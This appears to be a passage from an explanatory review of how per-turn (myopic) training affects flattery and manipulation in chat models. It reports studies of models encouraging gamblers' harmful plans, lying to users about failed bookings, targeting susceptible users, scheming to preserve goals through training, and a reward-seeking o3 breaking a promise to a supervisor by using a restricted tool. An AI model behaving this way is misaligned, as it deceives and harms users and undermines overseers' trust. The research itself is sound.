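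Swapping failed in the simulated news service. With population-based training, users' interests and the mix of users changed about as much as before. Without population-based training, swapping mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies diverging, so that good recommendations in one were no longer good in another.

In dialogue, several checkpoints could take turns replying in the same chat. If one flatters the user, a different one receives the resulting higher rating at the next turn, so the flatterer gains no advantage in the ranking. But each checkpoint would have to continue conversations that other models had started, which creates the mismatch that Gao and colleagues tried to fix. Conversations also diverge quickly, so the failure in the news service is probably a better guide to how this would work in dialogue than the success in the game.

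### Reading the score from the user's next message

A turn's score can depend on the user's next message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant while people use it. After each reply, the program waits for the user's next message and shows both to a judge model. The next message can be evidence about the reply, since a user who repeats a request, for example, is probably dissatisfied. The judge rates the reply several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward.

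The optimization horizon for these chats extends into the next turn because a reply's reward depends on what the user wrote after reading it. This makes training less myopic than it looks, given that it adds no rewards from later turns to the score. In the cover-letter chat, a user who received praise might write that it was a relief to hear, which a judge could score +1. A user who received the clarifying question might name the job, for a 0, and one who received general advice might complain that it doesn't fit the job, for a −1. FLATTER would then win at γ = 0, because the good mood that later produces the second rating also raises the first reply's score, even though the second rating itself isn't counted. This is a small version of what Farquhar and colleagues saw when they based approval on a simulated outcome and the hack returned.

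The signal can change a model quickly. Wang and colleagues simulated a student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. When they trained one small Qwen model for all three users with these scores, it took an average of 14.1 sessions to satisfy a user's preference with its first reply three times in a row. Also training it on corrections from the next message reduced this to 10.3. The users had fixed preferences, so the experiment measures how fast the model adapted to them, not whether it learned to influence them.

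Kleine Buening and colleagues use the next message without a judge. They give the model its original prompt again, this time with the user's follow-up included, and check how the probability of each token in its earlier reply changes. The advantage of a token is

A = log [ probability with the follow-up / probability without it ]

If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the model gives the unwanted words a lower probability once it has the complaint in context. A token whose probability drops from 0.2 to 0.05 has an advantage of about −1.4, so training makes the model less likely to produce it in future. The method can penalize particular words, although it uses only the next message.

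Follow-up messages contain useful corrections, but training on them doesn't always help. Training on about 14,000 real conversations chosen for containing feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, from 49.3 to 51.9. A smaller Qwen model gained more on that test but got worse on difficult math and coding prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested another way to learn from such messages and found that it helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

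Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups can also reward evasive or misleading replies, and that their method can't distinguish harmless signals from manipulative ones. For example, a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain about it in the next message. The researchers didn't measure how often follow-ups reward such replies.

Meta's system for AI characters includes an even simpler signal, a prediction of whether the user will write again within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues used it only to help choose examples for further training, alongside predicted thumbs-up reactions, and relied mainly on annotators' preferences. If it were used as a reward, it could make conversations much longer, even though it predicts only whether the next message will come. For example, if users answer each reply with probability 0.8, a conversation contains five replies on average,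 and raising that probability to 0.9 through training doubles the average to ten.

### Later losses and earlier computation

There is also a connection between turns inside the network. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes a set of numbers called hidden states at every position in the text. Later positions read them through a mechanism called attention. When the program trains the model on a later token, it therefore also adjusts what the network computes at earlier positions. If ℓⱼ is the loss for the prediction at position j, and ∇ᵢ is the part of the gradient that passes through the computation at position i, the full gradient is

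Σᵢ Σ(j ≥ i) ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ

The terms with j greater than i follow from the chain rule and carry a later loss back to an earlier position. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes each hidden state as having two roles as a result, since it has to help predict the next token and also prepare information for later ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much these terms matter. They considered two explanations for why a network's features help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the network might compute something useless for the next token because it will help later. In breadcrumbs, the features that help with the next token might also happen to help later. To distinguish the two, they trained some models normally and others with gradients blocked from flowing from later tokens to earlier ones. They also call the second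 method myopic training, but it has nothing to do with rewards or γ.

On an artificial task designed to require preparation, the normal model was almost perfect, and the blocked one did only slightly better than a model that always answered zero. The difference was small on ordinary text, where a GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the gradients blocked. A model that couldn't read earlier tokens reached 5.33. In the Pythia family, the gap between normal and blocked training grew with model size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

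Later work found both effects. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories. Blocking the gradients raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap. But in Gemma 2, a larger pretrained model, the features with the most influence on later positions contributed less than others to predicting tokens several places ahead. Rofin and colleagues take this as support for breadcrumbs over planning.

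None of this by itself rewards a dialogue model for steering the user. For a two-turn conversation with γ = 0 and no baseline, the policy gradient is

r₁ ∇ log π(a₁ | h₁) + r₂ ∇ log π(a₂ | h₂)

The second term passes through the hidden states that the network computed while reading the first reply, but it treats the words of that reply as fixed. It can train the network to detect that the user enjoyed a compliment and to use this when writing the second reply. Reinforcing the compliment itself based on the second rating would require the term r₂ ∇ log π(a₁ | h₁), which γ = 0 removes. The experiments by Wu and colleagues have the same limit, because the later tokens came from a dataset and did not depend on the model's earlier predictions.

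The model uses the same weights for every turn, so a weight update based on the second reply's rating can also change what the model would write in the first. The size of that effect depends on how similarly the network handles the two situations, not on whether the first reply caused the second rating.

Splitting the conversation into separate training examples doesn't remove the connection. Masking the history removes the loss on those tokens, but the gradient from the response still passes through the hidden states computed there. With the same text and the same multipliers, the gradients from the separate examples add up to exactly the gradient from the single sequence. A developer who trains on one response at a time only to remove this connection therefore gains no extra protection.

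## Whether a model trained turn by turn acts only for the present turn

Even if a developer closes all these routes, so that training reinforces each response only for its own score, the finished model might still take later turns into account. Setting γ to 0 determines which responses become more likely, but not how the model produces them.

In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the model's decisions ignore everything after the present step. They argue that myopic training may lead to myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. Ngo and Shah agreed on this point, though they disagreed about the value of an overseer's approval.

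In the cover-letter example with an overseer's forecast, ASK scores 0.9 and has the highest return at γ = 0. One model might open with ASK because it has learned that questions score well when a request is vague. Another might predict the edit it could write at the next turn and choose ASK because it makes that edit possible. Both give the same reply and get the same score, so training doesn't favor either. They would behave differently only in a chat where the best reply for the whole conversation scores poorly at the present turn.

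Training on a score that contains a forecast may even favor a model that predicts. For example, a programmer might rate each proposed software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. A model that makes the same guess can find features that score well, so myopic training strengthens its habit of forecasting. The model still uses the forecast only to earn the present rating. Predicting later turns is harmless in itself, and good clarifying questions may require it. Myopic training is supposed to prevent the model from accepting a lower score now in exchange for a higher one later.

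### A button that costs the next episode

Xu and Hubinger study this trade-off between present and future reward with a simple test. An agent can press a button that earns +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. In per-response training, each response is its own episode, so pressing the button means taking a better score on this turn and a worse one on the next. A myopic agent should always press. Pressing is reassuring because an agent that refrains gives up reward now for reward later, which is also how a deceptive model would get through training. Xu and Hubinger assume that the agent optimizes only for the current episode's reward, then look for reasons it might still refrain.

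One reason a model trained turn by turn might not act only for the present turn is that the agents in successive episodes reason alike. An agent that can gain 1 point by taking 10 from its successor might conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too. It would then give up 1 point but avoid losing 10, and come out 9 points ahead. The same network writes every turn of a chat, so a sophisticated enough model could reason this way about its own earlier replies.

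However, myopic training works against this reasoning. Whatever the predecessor did, pressing earns one more point in the current episode, so the update favors pressing. The game Krueger and colleagues used has the same structure, and their basic policy-gradient agents almost always learned to take the immediate gain. The argument is more worrying for a model that starts to reason this way after training ends.

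Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing instead takes 10 points from every agent that exists after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10p, which is negative once p exceeds 10%. A model has little such uncertainty within one conversation, since it can see from the history which turn it has reached. It could more easily be unsure whether it is in training or in real use.

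The last problem Xu and Hubinger raise is that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. An agent could, for example, myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Knowing that a model is myopic therefore never proves that it is safe. The most troubling case is a model whose goal is to do well in training, which they consider unlikely in practice because that goal is more complicated than most training objectives.

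A chatbot that acts only to make the user feel good at each turn has no plan, but its compliments still affect later turns. Meta's models shortened conversations by saying goodbye, and nothing in their training required them to plan this.

### Where a longer view could come from

Models also learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, including novels, interviews and sales transcripts in which people ask a question in order to use the answer later, or praise someone before asking for a favor. A model that predicts such text well has to continue these plans, so it may be able to carry out multi-turn strategies before it receives any reward. Chen and colleagues' math model, for example, learned to hold off answering by imitating example chats.

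Per-response training can preserve a plan already under way. Suppose the history contains the assistant's promise to ask about the job first and edit the letter afterwards. A rater will probably score the edit highly because it now fits the conversation, so training at γ = 0 strengthens the habit of following through. The promise gets no credit for the later edit, but training doesn't discourage making it either if it doesn't lower the score at turn 1.

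A character trained one turn at a time can also persist across turns. For example, a developer might produce a warm companion by rewarding individual warm replies. If warm people in the training text also tend to want their friends to stay and talk, the model may reproduce that wish, even though no rater scored it. This is a conjecture about how models generalize from a few traits to a whole personality.

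A model trained turn by turn might also learn a goal that extends to later turns. "Make the user happy" is simpler than "make the user happy with this reply and ignore all later ones", and a network could learn the simpler goal if both lead to the same replies in training. This argument isn't decisive, because agreeing with whatever the user has just written is simpler still and requires no goal.

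A more speculative argument starts with a model that already has a goal its developers don't want. If the model cares only about the present, it pursues that goal openly and scores badly, whereas if it cares about the future, it may do what the developers want for now to stop training from changing its goal. Training could therefore make the model care about the future because doing so raises its current score. The argument assumes that the model understands its own training, and that it is easier to change how far ahead the model cares than to correct its goal.

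Developers also deliberately try to make models care about long-term outcomes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behavior during training in order to gain power, Joe Carlsmith points out that companies typically train chatbots to be harmless using short interactions, but want them to avoid causing harm long after those interactions end. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help a user build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. Carlsmith thinks that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about outcomes beyond the episode, whether the training episodes are long or short.

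The same applies on a smaller scale to an overseer who rewards clarifying questions for their later usefulness. The overseer wants the model to aim for a good letter. A model that learns to do so is aiming for results in later turns, and it might pursue them in ways the overseer didn't foresee.

### What removing the incentive still does

The horizon still matters, because counting later scores reinforces behavior that raises them. Myopic training does not reinforce a multi-turn strategy for raising later scores, and it weakens the strategy if it lowers the present turn's score.

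The size of the difference depends partly on α, the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model μ. The best policy for a single response is

π(a | h) ∝ μ(a | h) × exp( score of a / α )

Suppose α is 0.1 and the reference model has learned from human conversations to open with FLATTER as often as with ANSWER. With immediate ratings and γ = 0, FLATTER scores 0.1 less than ANSWER, and training reduces it to about 37% of ANSWER's frequency. With γ = 1 and the later ratings held fixed, FLATTER scores 0.5 more and becomes about 148 times as common as ANSWER. Myopic training (γ = 0) therefore leaves some of the inherited flattery, but this is far better than greatly increasing it.

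If both openings had scored the same at turn 1, myopic training would have left them equally common. Myopic training removes a multi-turn strategy only if the model uses the strategy during training and gets a lower immediate score for it. In the MONA gridworld, for example, an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training learned to stop.

Carlsmith also argues that a system that cares only about immediate reward can be useful for long-term work. Someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year could ask such a system for the next step, judge it, and reward it at once. If the person can recognize good steps without being able to invent them, the system earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the money. If the person judges badly, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, rather than a plan to take power.

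Carlsmith lists several reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be too hard for people to judge even one step at a time. Developers may not be able to control which goals a model ends up with. A capable short-term system might be easy to turn into a long-term one, and systems trained directly on long-term results might perform better. For ordinary chat, the first problem seems the least serious, since a reviewer can usually tell whether a question or an edit helps. Whether developers can control the model's goals is harder to settle by argument.

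### Manipulation learned from user ratings

Training on users' ratings can produce serious manipulation when each conversation contains only one response. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, in four kinds of simulated conversation.

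| Conversation | Model responses | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | The user asks about a contested topic and reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking assistance | 2 | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
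| Action advice | 2 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To nudge the user towards trying it |

A language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. In every round, the program collected new conversations and kept the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. It then trained on them using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from replies labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs to compare.

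Every response in a selected conversation gets the same label. In the two-response conversations, the first response therefore shares the credit for the second rating, just as it would if the whole conversation received a single score. Williams and colleagues describe the conversation's score as the sum of its ratings in one place and as their average in another. The difference could matter because simulated users sometimes left early, and a sum would also reward the model for keeping them in the chat.

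Harmful behavior also appeared in therapy talk and political questions, where there is no later turn whose score could be credited to an earlier reply. Across the four settings, it took only a few rounds of training to appear. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about taking medicine from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model earns its reward within a single reply by telling her what she wants to hear. It calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

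A model can learn to give such replies even when only a few users reward them. In one version of therapy talk, 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to give each group what it rated highly. It identified the susceptible users from personality notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When the notes instead said that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to tell them apart by color, and did so faster than it had with the personality notes.

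The model could also find out during the conversation which users were susceptible. In another experiment, half the users were susceptible, but both groups opened with the same kinds of message, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. After training, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. When the opening messages held only faint clues, the model had trouble telling users apart with one response but not with two.

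A longer conversation can make manipulation easier by revealing more about the user, even when early replies get no credit for later ratings. With a discount factor of γ = 0, training would still reinforce a second reply that exploits what the first exchange revealed, but it would not reinforce the first reply for drawing out that information.

Action advice most resembles FLATTER. If the model's first response persuades the simulated user to try the harmful activity, the user has a good experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model got users to go ahead much more often, for instance by leaving out the risks. Myopic training would remove the part of the incentive that comes from the second rating, but the experiment doesn't show how much nudging would remain. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead so reliably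 to happier users.

They also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior didn't increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation over long horizons to become more effective as methods improve. That expectation is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence either way, because a model that fails to learn over ten steps can't show what successful learning would produce. A better test would keep the users and the model the same, vary only how much later ratings count, and measure manipulation at each setting. Farquhar and colleagues made a comparison like this for loan decisions and programming, but not for chats with users.

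Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing training conversations that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful often helped, but in booking assistance the model went from lying about failed bookings to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

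These experiments used language models as users, so they don't measure how often real people would reward such replies. The more robust finding is that a few exploitable ratings are enough to produce such replies, and that the model can exploit those ratings in a single turn.

### A short horizon and a flattering GPT-4o

The same thing may have happened with real users in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

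OpenAI gave a longer explanation on May 2. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. It initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs reward probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory, which lets the chatbot use information from a person's earlier chats, also made flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

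Changing the weights on reward scores can produce flattery without changing the horizon. Suppose the main reward model scores ANSWER 0.7 and FLATTER 0.5, while a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings model has weight w and the main model has weight 1 − w, FLATTER gets the higher combined score when w exceeds 0.4, even though the calculation includes no later turns.

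OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It does show that scoring each response separately doesn't prevent flattery when users like it immediately. OpenAI's evaluations of the model's behavior before the launch generally looked good, but none tested specifically for flattery.

OpenAI responded by planning to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This lengthens the training horizon, whereas MONA shortens it. OpenAI's plan could work if people come to resent empty praise, or find out later that the advice was bad, as the customers in the RLHS study did. But someone who enjoys the praise for months may also report being satisfied for months, so a long-term score helps only if flattery can't raise it.

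### Traits that spread without a reward

Training can also strengthen traits that the reward doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a change in a population to the link between a trait and reproductive success. In reinforcement learning, a response's score takes the place of reproductive success. For a small update with step size η, the simplest form of the idea is

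change in the trait's average ≈ η × Cov(score, trait)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses with the trait tend to score higher. Suppose half of a model's replies end with a hook for the next turn, such as an offer to reveal one more tip. Raters find these replies a little friendlier and give them an average of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the rest. The covariance is 0.025, so with η = 1 the share of replies with a hook rises from 50% to about 52.5% in one update. Further training at γ = 0 would keep raising that share, and conversations would probably get longer, even though no rater wanted longer conversations.

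Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with GRPO, and its estimates closely followed the measured changes in traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures which pressures in training make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues want it to provide a shared basis for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate this subject, which would include the arguments above about characters and goals.

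A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this trait in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behavior and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two. If the behavior is then more common in the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards it, the model is acting on that belief.

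Later versions of o3 followed the grader more than earlier ones did. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues suggest that following the grader becomes more common because it scores well in many different training tasks.

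It isn't clear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but it differs from o3 in too many ways for the result to show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

If a dialogue model became reward-seeking, its effective horizon would depend on what it believed about its grader. A chatbot trained at γ = 0 might try to raise the rating of the whole conversation if it believed that people rate whole conversations. These experiments tested only coding style and honesty, but the same method could test this possibility. A researcher could train one copy of a chatbot on documents in which raters score each reply separately and another on documents in which they score the finished chat,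 then compare how often each copy opens with flattery.
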